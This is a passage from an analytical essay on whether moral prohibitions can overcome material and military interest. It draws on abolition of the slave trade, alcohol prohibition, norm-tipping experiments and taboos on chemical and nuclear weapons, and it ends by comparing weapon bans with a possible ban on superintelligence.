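Argentina is one of their main cases. After the army took power in 1976, it secretly kidnapped and killed thousands of people. Relatives got no help from the courts, but they and local human rights groups gave evidence to Amnesty International and to officials in Washington. The United States cut off military aid, an inter-American commission visited in 1979, and disappearances fell. In Mexico, soldiers shot student protesters in 1968, but the government faced little foreign pressure because hardly any groups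 yet existed to collect the facts and pass them on. Foreign pressure may not fully explain the fall in disappearances in Argentina, since by 1979 the army had already killed or driven out most of the people it was hunting. The pattern also depends on a government that wants something from abroad and on citizens who can get information out.

Amitav Acharya, who studies Asian politics, thinks such accounts give foreign campaigners too much credit. In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), he argues that local people decide which foreign norms succeed. They look for norms they can attach to a tradition they already value, then trim or rename them to fit. In the 1990s, Southeast Asian governments took up a European idea that rivals should discuss their security together, after local experts recast it to suit the region's habit of informal consultation. The same governments rejected a proposal to comment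 openly on one another's internal affairs, because it contradicted their rule against interference and no local tradition supported it.

Acharya's argument helps explain why missionaries did well against footbinding in China but badly against female genital cutting in colonial Kenya, a contrast that Keck and Sikkink also discuss. Chinese reformers could present natural feet as traditional and patriotic. In Kenya, Scottish missionaries demanded in 1929 that Kikuyu Christians renounce cutting. Many left to set up their own churches and schools, and nationalists defended the custom against a colonial power that had taken Kikuyu land. Acharya's theory is hard to test, though, because most societies have enough traditions that someone can find one to fit a norm after it has succeeded.

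Governments may also copy a prohibition for reasons that have little to do with morals. *The Global Diffusion of Law* (Simmons and colleagues, 2018) found that road links between countries helped explain which of them passed laws against human trafficking. A government whose neighbour cracks down has reason to fear that traffickers will move across the border. Simmons and colleagues argue that the laws spread largely because advocates presented trafficking more as organised crime, which states already wanted to fight, than as an abuse of human rights.

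### The 25 per cent experiment

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) varied the size of a campaign to see its effect on an artificial custom, which historians cannot do with real campaigns. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired people at random and showed both the same photograph of a face. Each person typed a name for it, earning money if the two names matched and losing money if they did not. Each group soon settled on one name.

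The experimenters then added people who were told to always use the same new name, whatever their partners did. In the five groups where these people made up less than 25 per cent, the old name survived, and on average only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new one at the end. In the five groups where they made up between 25 and 31 per cent, most of the others switched. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent. In one pair of groups, a single extra person was enough to make most of the others switch.

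A rough calculation shows why a minority can change the name a whole group uses. Suppose each player remembers the last twelve partners, about what Centola and colleagues inferred from people's choices, and uses whichever name most of them used. If 15 per cent of the group always use the new name, the chance that they make up at least seven of a player's last twelve partners is about 1 in 1,500. At 25 per cent, it is about 1 in 70. Each player who switches makes the next switch more likely, so above a certain point the change sustains itself, as it did among the ten officers who stopped duelling one after another.

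Centola and colleagues warn that the 25 per cent threshold is not universal. Earlier simulations had suggested 10 per cent, and studies of women in corporate leadership had suggested about 30. In their own model, the threshold is lower when people have shorter memories and only slightly higher when people are biased towards the old custom.

The experiment is good evidence that tipping points exist, but it is little help in predicting when a government will give up something valuable. No player made a living from the old name, and once the group had switched, the new name paid just as well. A country that gave up the slave trade while others continued, however, lost business to them. *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola and colleagues, 2018) explains that any player could meet any other. States deal mostly with neighbours, allies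 and trading partners, and a few states have far more influence than the rest. The similarity between the two thresholds, a quarter of the players and a third of the world's states, is probably a coincidence.

### The campaign that won and then lost

The campaign against alcohol is a useful check on this argument, because its supporters used many of the abolitionists' methods and for a time used them more effectively. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, founded in Ohio in 1874, had branches around the world and presented governments with a petition that it said represented more than seven million people. The Anti-Saloon League, founded in 1893, backed any politician who would vote its way, regardless of his party or whether he drank. Eventually 46 of the 48 American states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment, which banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks from January 1920.

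An observer that year might have thought a cascade was beginning. Russia, Finland, Iceland, Norway and most Canadian provinces had banned alcohol, with varying strictness. American campaigners had founded the World League Against Alcoholism in 1919 to spread prohibition to other countries. One of them, William "Pussyfoot" Johnson, lost an eye when medical students attacked him in London.

But the movement never came near a third of the world's states, and its own members could not sustain it. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated from deaths and arrests that American drinking first fell to about 30 per cent of its level before the ban, then rose to 60 or 70 per cent. Women had been central to the campaign for the ban, but from 1929 Pauline Sabin, a rich New York Republican, organised women against it. She argued that lawless drinking was now the greater danger to their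 children. The Depression made the jobs and tax revenue from a legal drinks trade attractive, and the states repealed the amendment in December 1933.

According to Finnemore and Sikkink, Keck and Sikkink argue that campaigns spread best when they seek legal equality or protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, especially if the causal link between the act and the harm is short. A slave ship, for example, harmed everyone in its hold. Temperance campaigners could point to beaten wives and hungry children, but most drinkers did not beat anyone. This explanation is plausible, but it would be more convincing if someone had predicted the results in advance.

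The two bans also differed in how much they required of the public. The Act of 1807 put a limited number of merchants and captains out of business, but Britons who had signed petitions could still consume sugar. The Eighteenth Amendment required tens of millions of people to give up drinking, which many of them did not think was wrong, because American campaigners had won legislators' votes without persuading enough drinkers. The law was also easy to break, since people could make alcohol at home.

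Foreign sellers had an interest too. Spain told Iceland that it would stop buying Icelandic fish on favourable terms unless Icelanders bought Spanish wine. Fish was Iceland's main export, and in 1922 the Icelandic parliament let Spanish wine back in.

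## Can a prohibition beat material interest? Suppressing the Atlantic slave trade

Iceland gave up part of its ban on alcohol so that it could keep selling fish. On the materialist view, most conflicts between morals and money end this way, and people condemn a profitable practice only once it stops making money. The Atlantic slave trade is the hardest case for that view. Britain was the largest slave-trading nation when it banned the trade in 1807, and it then spent sixty years trying to make other countries ban it too. Materialists can easily explain this only if slavery was already failing as a business.

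### The case that slavery had stopped paying

The historian Eric Williams made the materialist case in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), arguing against British historians who treated abolition as a national good deed. The Victorian historian W. E. H. Lecky, for example, had placed abolition "among the three or four perfectly virtuous pages" in the history of nations.

Williams argued that profits from slavery helped to pay for Britain's industrial revolution, and that the new industries then had no use for slavery. On his account, the sugar islands of the British West Indies declined after American independence cut them off from their main supplier of food and timber. The islands survived because high duties kept foreign sugar out of Britain, which raised the price for everyone else. Manufacturers wanted cheap food for their workers and larger markets than the islands offered. As manufacturers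 gained power, Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807, slavery in 1833 and the special sugar duties in 1846. Williams regarded the three measures as a single attack on the planters.

His account explains why a Parliament of landowners and merchants acted when it did, after ignoring the moral arguments for decades. It also explains why Britain went on buying slave-grown cotton from the United States after freeing its own slaves.

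Later defenders of Williams make a narrower claim. David Beck Ryden argues in *Does Decline Make Sense?* (2001) that a crisis among sugar planters was critical to the timing of abolition. According to a 2009 review of his work in the German journal *sehepunkte*, overproduction made the price of sugar fall steeply in 1806. Until then the government had good reason to protect the planters, because duties from the Caribbean trade sometimes funded 40 per cent of its wartime spending. With too much sugar on the market, members of Parliament could vote to stop importing captives without fearing a shortage.

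### The case that it was still profitable

The historian Seymour Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, replied that British slavery was at the height of its potential in 1807, and that public pressure forced Parliament to damage the country's economy. He used the same kind of trade statistics as Williams. According to a summary in The New York Review of Books, West Indian trade with Britain grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The islands' share of British overseas trade peaked in the early nineteenth century and began its long decline well after abolition.

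In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape (1999) give figures that support him. British ships carried 52 per cent of the captives who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805 and 1806. Both shares were rising. In the 35 years after the ban, sugar output in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled. By 1850 Britain's share of world sugar had fallen to 15 per cent.

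The economic historian David Eltis draws the same conclusion from his own data. The legal scholar Jenny Martinez quotes his view in *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law* (2008) that in 1800 a self-interested Britain "should have been actively encouraging the slave trade". The decline that Williams described happened mostly after abolition and largely because of it.

The glut Ryden describes could still explain why the bill passed in 1807 instead of a few years later. But it shows that planters were expanding too fast, not that slavery was obsolete, and it cannot explain why Britain spent the next six decades chasing foreign slave ships. Williams's argument is stronger on the sugar duties, since Parliament chose cheap sugar in 1846 over the objections of most abolitionists.

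Historians who reject Eric Williams's account of decline often still see a link between capitalism and abolition. David Brion Davis suggested that condemning slavery made wage labour look respectable, which suited employers. Thomas Haskell thought that long-distance trade taught people to trace the distant effects of their actions, so that someone buying sugar in Leeds could feel responsible for a death in Jamaica. Both explanations could hold even if abolition lost money.

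### What the campaign cost

Kaufmann and Pape wanted to know when states make large sacrifices for foreigners. They count a policy as costly moral action only if its supporters openly justify it on moral grounds and it harms the country's own citizens on balance, in money, lives or security. Many citizens must also know that the policy requires sacrifice, and the main political groups, especially its strongest supporters, must share in that sacrifice. Foreign aid that obliges the recipient to buy the donor's goods would therefore not count.

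They estimate what the campaign cost Britain in an average year between 1808 and 1867:

| Source of loss | Share of national income (%) |
|---|---|
| Diplomacy, courts and naval patrols | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Slave trade, including goods supplied to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
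| Shipping of sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Total as printed | 1.78 |

The rows add up to 1.95. The difference from the stated total is exactly the figure for exports to West Africa, which Kaufmann and Pape may have left out because it overlaps with the goods supplied to slave traders. They do not show how they calculated the rows.

Only the first two rows, 0.14 per cent of national income, are money the government spent. Nearly everything else is an estimate of what Britons would have earned or saved if the country had kept its slave trade. These estimates depend on how fast the British colonies would have grown and on what merchants and sailors did instead. A Liverpool shipowner who stopped carrying captives could carry cotton, so counting all his lost slaving business would overstate his loss.

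According to Martinez, Eltis found that the direct cost of suppression between 1816 and 1862 roughly equalled Britain's total profits from the slave trade between 1761 and 1807. Those direct costs are the smallest row in the table, so the 0.55 per cent for the slave trade probably includes a great deal of ordinary business as well as profit, and much of that business could have moved elsewhere. The true cost may have been well below 1.8 per cent.

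Even a third of that figure would be large by modern standards. Between 1975 and 1996, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent of their output in aid without commercial conditions. Norway, the most generous, gave about 0.81 per cent. Giving up advanced AI, however, might cost a country far more.

About 5,000 Britons also died, mostly sailors who caught diseases off West Africa. British searches of foreign ships caused war scares with the United States and Spain and a long quarrel with France. Kaufmann and Pape think the quarrel pushed Britain towards an alliance with Russia and so contributed to the Crimean War, but their argument depends on several uncertain steps.

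Britons had a fair idea that ending slavery and the slave trade was costing them money. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield told Parliament that they expected to lose exports to Africa but wanted the slave trade abolished anyway. In 1833 Parliament voted £20 million to compensate slave owners, which officials expected to require a 4 per cent tax rise for ten years. The enslaved people received nothing. From 1835 to 1846, duties that favoured sugar grown by free labour cost consumers at least £5 million a year.

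Martinez concedes in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of International Human Rights Law* that Britain would probably not have campaigned so hard if abolition had been devastating. So Britain's record shows that a rich country will accept a noticeable loss for a moral cause, but not that it will risk ruin for one.

### Why Britain paid

Most educated Britons already thought slavery was wrong in the 1770s, but few were willing to pay to end it. Kaufmann and Pape attribute the later willingness to pay to the growth of the Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Baptists, Quakers and Methodists. Many Dissenters believed that God punished nations as well as individuals. They saw slavery as part of a corrupt system at home, in which aristocrats and bishops protected planters, and planters persecuted Dissenting missionaries. They thought ending slavery was one way to save England,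 so they were not swayed by arguments about lost trade.

Much of this evidence comes from sermons, pamphlets and speeches, whose writers chose arguments to persuade an English audience. Some of these writers may have cared more about Africans than their warnings of divine punishment suggest.

The Dissenters were always a minority, so they needed allies. Politicians often build majorities by logrolling, in which each group votes for the other's favourite measure. The abolitionists in Parliament, whom opponents nicknamed the Saints, would not compromise on slavery and agreed on little else, so they had few votes to trade. Kaufmann and Pape call it a "saintly logroll" when a larger party supports such a group's cause anyway, because it needs the popularity or fears losing power.

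In 1807 the governing class was fighting France and suppressing political dissent at home, and it wanted to look responsive to the public. Abolishing the slave trade threatened its power less than extending the vote would have. After the Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to many middle-class men, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of the electorate. That December, voters elected between 140 and 200 candidates who had pledged to support emancipation, and Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act the next year. In 1841 the government fell after it proposed letting in more slave-grown sugar and 33 of its own members deserted it. For the next two decades the gap between the main parties was usually smaller than the Dissenting vote, so few ministers wanted to risk losing it.

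Foreign campaigners contributed little to the British abolition movement. An American Quaker's pamphlet influenced John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, but after the early 1780s the movement relied on its own arguments and money. Its links with French abolitionists hurt it, because after 1792 conservatives could call its leaders revolutionaries. In the 1840s such links hurt the French abolitionists instead, and they had to distance themselves from Britain.

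This does not fit well with Keck and Sikkink's boomerang pattern, in which campaigners abroad put pressure on a reluctant government. But Kaufmann and Pape studied only one country, which they chose because its sacrifice was so extreme, and they admit that the case cannot also test the theory they built from it. They also explain only why Britain acted. Brazil and Cuba had no comparable bloc of Dissenting voters, so Britain had to try other methods there.

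### Treaties and the right of search

During the wars with Napoleon, international law allowed Britain to search ships for enemy goods, and British captains used these searches to seize slave ships. In 1808 they captured the *Amedie*, an American ship carrying 105 captives towards Cuba. The judges in London presumed the slave trade illegal unless the ship's owner could prove that his country permitted it.

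Peace removed that opportunity. In 1817 a British judge ruled that the navy had been wrong to seize a French slave ship, *Le Louis*, because no country could search another's ships in peacetime unless they were pirates or a treaty allowed it. A slaver was therefore safe from the world's strongest navy if he sailed under the flag of a country that had not agreed to searches.

Britain tried to buy that agreement, although the Netherlands needed little persuasion. In 1814 it offered France money or a Caribbean island, and it offered Spain a loan of ten million dollars, but both refused. In January 1815 Portugal agreed to stop trading slaves north of the equator in return for £300,000 and the cancellation of a debt. The next month, at the Congress of Vienna, the European powers condemned the slave trade without setting a date for ending it. In 1817 Spain accepted £400,000 and promised a complete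 ban from 1820.

By 1818 all three countries had signed treaties with Britain that let each side's warships search the other's merchant ships. Since British ships made most of the captures, foreigners suspected that Britain was using the slave trade as an excuse to control the seas. Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, had his own doubts and wrote privately that "morals were never well taught by the sword."

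### The mixed courts

The treaties also created courts, known as mixed commissions, with one judge from each country. Martinez calls them the first international human rights courts. A captain who found captives on a ship took it to the court in Sierra Leone or to one in the partner's territory, such as Havana or Rio de Janeiro. If the two judges disagreed, they drew lots to decide which country's arbitrator would cast the deciding vote. The courts' rulings could not be appealed.

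When the judges condemned a ship, officials auctioned it and gave the captives certificates of freedom. Those who had seized the ship received a share of the money. The courts could not punish the slave ship's crew, who often went back to sea on another.

Chance mattered less than this design suggests, because foreign judges were often absent. In the Anglo-Brazilian court at Sierra Leone, British judges decided 81 of the 109 cases alone. The judges disagreed in ten of the other 28, and each time the arbitrator sided with his own country's judge. Altogether, the courts at Sierra Leone condemned 484 ships and released 29.

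The mixed courts heard more than 600 cases and freed nearly 80,000 people, about 65,000 of them at Sierra Leone. In their busiest years they tried roughly one in five or six known slaving voyages. The true share was probably lower, because court records are one of the main sources for the list of voyages. Freedom meant less in Havana and Rio, where the authorities hired out freed Africans as apprentices for years. Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary who pushed suppression hardest, described them as "virtually slaves".

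### How slavers avoided the navy

Slavers learned to exploit gaps in the treaties. At first, a naval captain could usually seize a ship only if captives were already on board, so a slaver could wait off the African coast with chains and extra water barrels in full view. Britain pressed its partners to accept an equipment clause, which allowed courts to condemn a ship for carrying such gear. When one country closed a gap, slavers tended to switch to another country's flag.

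| Year | Change in the rules | What slavers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1831 | France accepted mutual searches | Largely stopped using the French flag |
| 1835 | Spain accepted the equipment clause | Switched to the Portuguese flag |
| 1839 | Britain began seizing Portuguese slavers without Portugal's consent | Increasingly sailed with no flag |
| 1842 | Portugal signed a stricter treaty | Avoided the Portuguese flag |
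| 1850s | The United States still refused British searches | Used the American flag, or none, on voyages to Cuba |

The case of the *Maria da Gloria* shows how the gaps affected captives. A British warship captured her with more than 400 captives on board. The court at Rio refused the case because she was Portuguese, not Brazilian, so a naval crew took her back across the Atlantic to Sierra Leone. The judges there found that the navy had seized her south of the equator, where Portugal's treaty did not apply, so they had to return her to her owner. She then set out across the Atlantic a third time with the surviving captives.

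For decades the trade barely shrank. Slavers landed an estimated 609,000 people in the Americas in the first decade of the nineteenth century, and shipped an average of 525,000 a decade from 1811 to 1850. In the late 1840s they shipped more than 78,000 captives a year from West Africa, nearly as many as in the 1780s. Britain had helped increase the trade by ending its higher duties on foreign sugar in 1846, which encouraged planters in Brazil and Cuba to buy more slaves.

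Despite these totals, the patrols may have had some effect. The price of slaves in the Americas rose, which suggests that the navy made captives harder to supply and that the trade would otherwise have grown faster. But many people at the time thought the campaign had failed. William Smith, a former judge at Sierra Leone, told Parliament that no system was likely to work while planters wanted slaves. In March 1850 the House of Commons voted 232 to 154 against withdrawing from the treaties and bringing the ships home.

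### Brazil and Cuba

In 1826 Brazil promised to end its slave trade in return for British recognition of its independence, but its officials ignored the landings of enslaved Africans. When its treaty with Britain on searches and mixed courts expired in 1845, Brazil refused to renew it. The British Parliament then authorised the navy to seize Brazilian slave ships and try their crews in British courts, on the debatable ground that an earlier treaty had made them pirates.

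In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and one warship exchanged fire with a fort. Brazil could not risk a war with Britain. That September it passed a new law against the trade, and this time it enforced the law on land. Slavers landed more than 30,000 captives in Brazil in 1850, about 5,000 in 1851 and none in 1853.

Brazilian opinion had also been turning against the trade, so the warships may have hastened a change already under way. But the trade collapsed quickly after decades of treaties and patrols had failed, which is strong evidence that force mattered. The collapse also shows that the trade was most vulnerable on shore, because ships could hide in the ocean but traders had to land and sell hundreds of captives. This supports Nadelmann's view that a prohibition works best against activities that are easy to police, provided that the government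 where they take place wants to police them.

The slave trade to Cuba, a Spanish colony, lasted longer. Britain avoided attacking slavers in Cuban waters because many flew the American flag and the United States might have used a clash as an excuse to annex the island. By 1860 the British navy was doing very little there.

The American Civil War changed this. President Lincoln's government thought the slave trade was wrong, and it also wanted to keep Britain from helping the Confederacy. In 1862 it agreed to a treaty with Britain that allowed mutual searches and set up mixed courts. Secretary of State William Seward asked only that the treaty appear to be an American idea, so the diplomats made up letters in which the United States proposed it. The new courts never heard a case, because slavers stopped using the American flag. Cuba banned further slave imports in 1867, and the Atlantic trade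 ended.

Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the trade and say that Brazil and Cuba gave way to British coercion. The claim about coercion is convincing for Brazil but less so for Cuba. Martinez also points to falling sugar prices, stricter local enforcement and a growing belief that slavery itself was doomed. The United States was the critical state in Cuba's case, and it joined the suppression effort largely because of its Civil War, which Britain had not caused.

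### From the League of Nations to Mauritania

Slavery continued after the Atlantic trade ended. Brazil kept it until 1888, and slave traders still crossed the Sahara and the Indian Ocean. In the 1880s and 1890s European governments used the suppression of African slavery to justify conquering most of the continent. Many colonial officials then tolerated slavery for decades because they relied on local chiefs who owned slaves. In Sierra Leone, where the busiest mixed courts had sat, slavery remained legal in the interior until 1928.

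The League of Nations, founded in 1920, turned the prohibition into a general treaty. Its Slavery Convention of 1926 defined slavery as treating a person as property and committed governments to abolish it "progressively and as soon as possible". The convention set no deadline and gave nobody a right to search or inspect, and the main penalty for breaking it was embarrassment. To join the League in 1923, Ethiopia had to promise to act against slavery, but it moved slowly, and Mussolini used Ethiopian slavery as an excuse to invade in 1935. Emperor Haile Selassie abolished slavery in 1942, after British and Ethiopian forces had restored him to power.

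The last countries to abolish slavery needed much less forcing than Brazil had. Qatar abolished it in 1952 and Saudi Arabia in 1962, and both compensated slave owners. Oman followed in 1970 and Mauritania in 1981. By then every other government condemned slavery, at least officially, and rulers with oil money could hire workers instead of owning them. Abolition now served both their reputation and their interests, so we cannot tell from these cases which mattered more.

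Mauritania made slaveholding a crime only in 2007, and some families there still live in hereditary bondage. The International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people worldwide were in forced labour in 2021. Those who profit from forced labour hide or deny it, and no government defends a right to own people.

### Would slavery have ended anyway?

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition depended on events that could easily have gone differently. He thinks that without the Quakers' early campaign or Britain's particular politics, slavery might still be legal and common in much of the world. He relies partly on Brown's account of why British disapproval turned into a movement only after the American Revolution.

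Others think any industrial world would probably have abolished slavery. Many states ended slavery or serfdom within about a century, although their governments had little in common. Vermont banned adult slavery in 1777, revolutionary France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and the Russian tsar freed the serfs in 1861. Industrial growth also brought cities, newspapers and a middle class that owned no slaves, which gave campaigners an audience. On this view, Britain's politics affected when slavery ended more than whether it ended.

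The cluster of dates is weaker evidence than it looks because the countries influenced one another, a difficulty known as Galton's problem. Quakers wrote to one another across the Atlantic, French and American revolutionaries read the same books, and the British navy pressed almost every country with a coast to end the trade. It is also hard to argue that industry had no use for slaves, since enslaved men worked at the Tredegar ironworks in Virginia and Cuban planters used railways and steam-powered mills. The Netherlands was a rich commercial country with a free press, but it had only a small anti-slavery movement and kept slavery in Suriname until 1863.

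Slave prices are one kind of evidence that could help decide between the two views. If modern industry was making slavery obsolete, prices should have fallen before abolition. In the American South they were near their peak in 1860, which favours MacAskill. But prices measure only what owners expected to earn, so they cannot show whether voters or soldiers would eventually have ended slavery while it was still profitable.

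A better test would be an industrialising country that had little contact with British campaigners or warships, but hardly any existed by 1850. Russia comes closest. The tsar abolished serfdom after Russia lost the Crimean War and because he feared a peasant revolt, and censorship left little room for a mass campaign. This supports the view that abolition was likely. But Russian reformers knew that western Europe regarded serfdom as backward, and Russia was only beginning to industrialise.

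Some industrial states used forced labour when they stopped caring about foreign opinion. The Soviet Union sent millions of people to labour camps from the 1930s and began to wind the system down only after Stalin died in 1953. Nazi Germany forced millions of foreigners to work in its factories, mines and farms during the Second World War. German companies paid the state for the use of concentration camp prisoners until the Allied armies arrived.

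## Do prohibitions hold when the forbidden thing gives power? Evidence from weapons

Nazi Germany had about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent that its enemies lacked, yet its army hardly ever used gas in battle, even when it was losing the war. Hitler had reason to fear retaliation, because his chemical experts had wrongly told him that the Allies probably had nerve agents too, and Allied bombers could reach every German city. Conscience can't explain the restraint, since the regime murdered more than a million people with other gases in its camps.

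Weapons are a harder test of theories of moral change than duelling is. A gentleman who refused to duel risked his peers' contempt, but that risk shrank as more of them refused. A state that gives up a weapon may lose a war to one that keeps it, and the advantage of keeping it can grow as other states give it up.

An unused weapon is good evidence of a moral prohibition only when it would have been useful and the victim could not have hit back. Suppose that an attacker gains 5 points by gassing an enemy's troops and loses 8 if the enemy gasses his own troops in return. If *q* is the chance of retaliation and *s* is the number of points he loses through shame and foreign condemnation, he holds back when 8*q* + *s* is more than 5. When retaliation is certain, even a ruler with no conscience holds back, because 8 is more than 5. When the enemy cannot retaliate, a ruler holds back only if *s*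 is more than 5. If using gas gains him only 1 point, a little fear or shame is enough to stop him.

### Chemical weapons

The political scientist Richard Price gives a moral explanation for restraint in the use of chemical weapons in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). People also condemned crossbows, firearms and submarines when they were new, but armies soon treated them as ordinary weapons. Price thinks gas was different partly because governments had banned it before anyone could use it. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, they promised not to fire shells whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. Nobody had such shells, so governments gave up little by agreeing.

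Germany evaded the promise in 1915 by releasing chlorine from cylinders, and gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. But the earlier ban gave people a reason to see gas as scandalous, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade its use in war. According to Price, many officers disliked gas and did little to prepare for it, which made it less useful in the next war. If he is right, gas had low military value partly because it was prohibited.

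The rival explanation is that armies avoided gas because it was unreliable and the enemy had it too. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether gas would help Britain. He wrote, "It is absurd to consider morality on this topic". The chiefs advised against gas because it would slow the Allied armies in France and invite attacks on British cities.

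Most of the countries that used gas after 1925 used it on people who could not retaliate with gas. Italy gassed Ethiopians from 1935, Japan gassed Chinese troops, and Iraq gassed Iranian soldiers and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s. These attacks suggest that *q* mattered a great deal and *s* rather little. The best evidence for Price's argument comes from the Pacific in 1945, when some American officers wanted to gas Japanese troops dug into island caves. Japan could hardly have retaliated against American cities, though it could have gassed more people in China. Franklin Roosevelt, who detested gas, had publicly promised not to use it first, and the United States never did.

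### Nuclear weapons since 1945

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation cannot explain this, because nuclear-armed states have repeatedly fought opponents that had no nuclear weapons. The United States lost about 58,000 soldiers in Vietnam without using one. Britain did not use one against Argentina in 1982, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan.

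Tannenwald also shows that American leaders treated the taboo as an obstacle before they accepted it. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state agreed that they would have to remove "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons," but they failed. By the 1960s, she argues, American officials discussed using nuclear weapons in Vietnam much less than one would expect given their military position.

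Using nuclear weapons in Vietnam would still have been risky, however, because North Vietnam's allies, China and the Soviet Union, both had the bomb. In 1967 scientists advising the Pentagon also found that nuclear weapons would have little military value there. Enemy troops were scattered through forests, so there were few good targets, and American bases would be easy to hit if the other side ever got such weapons. T. V. Paul, who has studied the same decisions, prefers to call non-use a tradition. He thinks leaders have kept to it mainly because they worried about their reputation and the precedent that using nuclear weapons would set.

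### Would the public approve?

Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) points out that if Americans hold a nuclear taboo, shifting the costs and benefits of a strike should not easily change their minds about it. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested this on a sample of American adults. Participants read a mock news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a laboratory in Syria. The United States could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either strike would kill about 1,000 civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the conventional strike's chance was 90, 70 or 45 per cent, depending on the version of the story.

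When a nuclear strike and a conventional one were equally likely to work, about 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. That share rose as the conventional missiles became less reliable, and it passed half when their chance of success was 45 per cent. More respondents said they would approve of a nuclear strike if the president had already ordered it, including almost half when conventional missiles would have worked just as well. *Atomic Aversion* concludes that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them largely by their military usefulness.

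The aversion was still real, because people with no preference between the weapons should have split about evenly when the results were the same. The researchers had also excluded participants who misremembered the odds, and such exclusions can distort an experiment's findings. Peter Aronow and two colleagues repeated the experiment without excluding anyone and concluded that military usefulness probably had a larger effect than the original study reported.

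In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published a harsher survey test. In their scenario, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. The president can order a march on Tehran and lose about 20,000 more soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 60 per cent of the Americans surveyed said they would approve of the bombing even if it killed two million civilians.

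Other researchers have since used the Iran story or similar ones. Janina Dill, working with Sagan and Valentino, found similar or greater willingness in Britain, France and Israel. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports experiments, begun in 2019, in which people's answers depended on the context and on traits such as political identity, gender and how punitive they were. It concludes that there is "no general human approach to nuclear weapons in war".

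Foreign opinion may restrain leaders less than they expect. Schwartz (2024) quotes a 1950 American policy paper that predicted Americans would probably support a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, but many people in allied countries would doubt it was just. He tested this idea by asking people in the United States and India about imaginary nuclear attacks and varying which country carried them out. He reports in Lawfare that people supported an attack by an allied or partner country at least as much as one by their own. Between 37 and 54 per cent supported nuclear use even by foreign countries. None of the imaginary targets had nuclear weapons, so the results do not show what people would think if retaliation were likely.

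Some evidence points the other way. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* describes an experiment in which people compared strikes that differed in weapon type, civilian deaths and chance of success. Even when deaths and effectiveness were equal, they liked cyber attacks most and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons least. They also accepted a lower chance of success to spare civilians. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that the share of Americans who opposed using the atomic bomb on Japan rose from 4.5 per cent in 1945 to 14.4 per cent in 2015. The share who wished the country had quickly dropped many more bombs fell from 22.7 to 2.9 per cent.

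*Nuclear Shibboleths* objects to the survey research on theoretical grounds. Tannenwald's argument is mostly about officials, who would have to give the order and answer for it, while the surveys ask ordinary people about an invented war. Reid Pauly studied records of American war games and found that the officials and experts who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The surveys also ask people whether they approve of a president's decision, which is easier than making it. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* adds that Americans' answers shift with the arguments they read in press reports. Surveys have also found majorities in favour of abolishing nuclear weapons among the same publics that support using them in these invented wars.

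The experiments are strong evidence that most Americans have not internalised a nuclear taboo. If a president thought a nuclear strike would save many American lives, public opinion probably would not stop it. The record of not using nuclear weapons in war since 1945 therefore depends heavily on a few leaders and advisers.

### Using a weapon and having one

Governments find it easier to agree not to use a weapon than to agree not to build it. The Geneva Protocol let them keep their poison gas, and many reserved the right to retaliate with it. This made the rule partly self-enforcing, since a victim usually knew about an attack and could respond in kind. A ban on possession lacks that protection because a government can break it in secret, and those that obeyed have no such weapon to retaliate with. A ban on building superintelligence would raise the same problem.

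Four weapons show how differently such bans can turn out:

| Weapon | Treaty against having it, and year in force | Inspection | Important states outside | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | None | Israel | A huge secret Soviet programme; no large-scale use in war |
| Chemical | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Regular, by an international agency | Egypt, Israel, North Korea | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023; Syria used gas after joining |
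| Anti-personnel landmines | Mine Ban Treaty, 1999 | No regular inspection | United States, Russia, China, India | Members destroyed over 55 million mines; several left from 2025 |
| Nuclear | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2021 | Relies on an existing nuclear agency | All nine nuclear-armed states | No member had any to give up |

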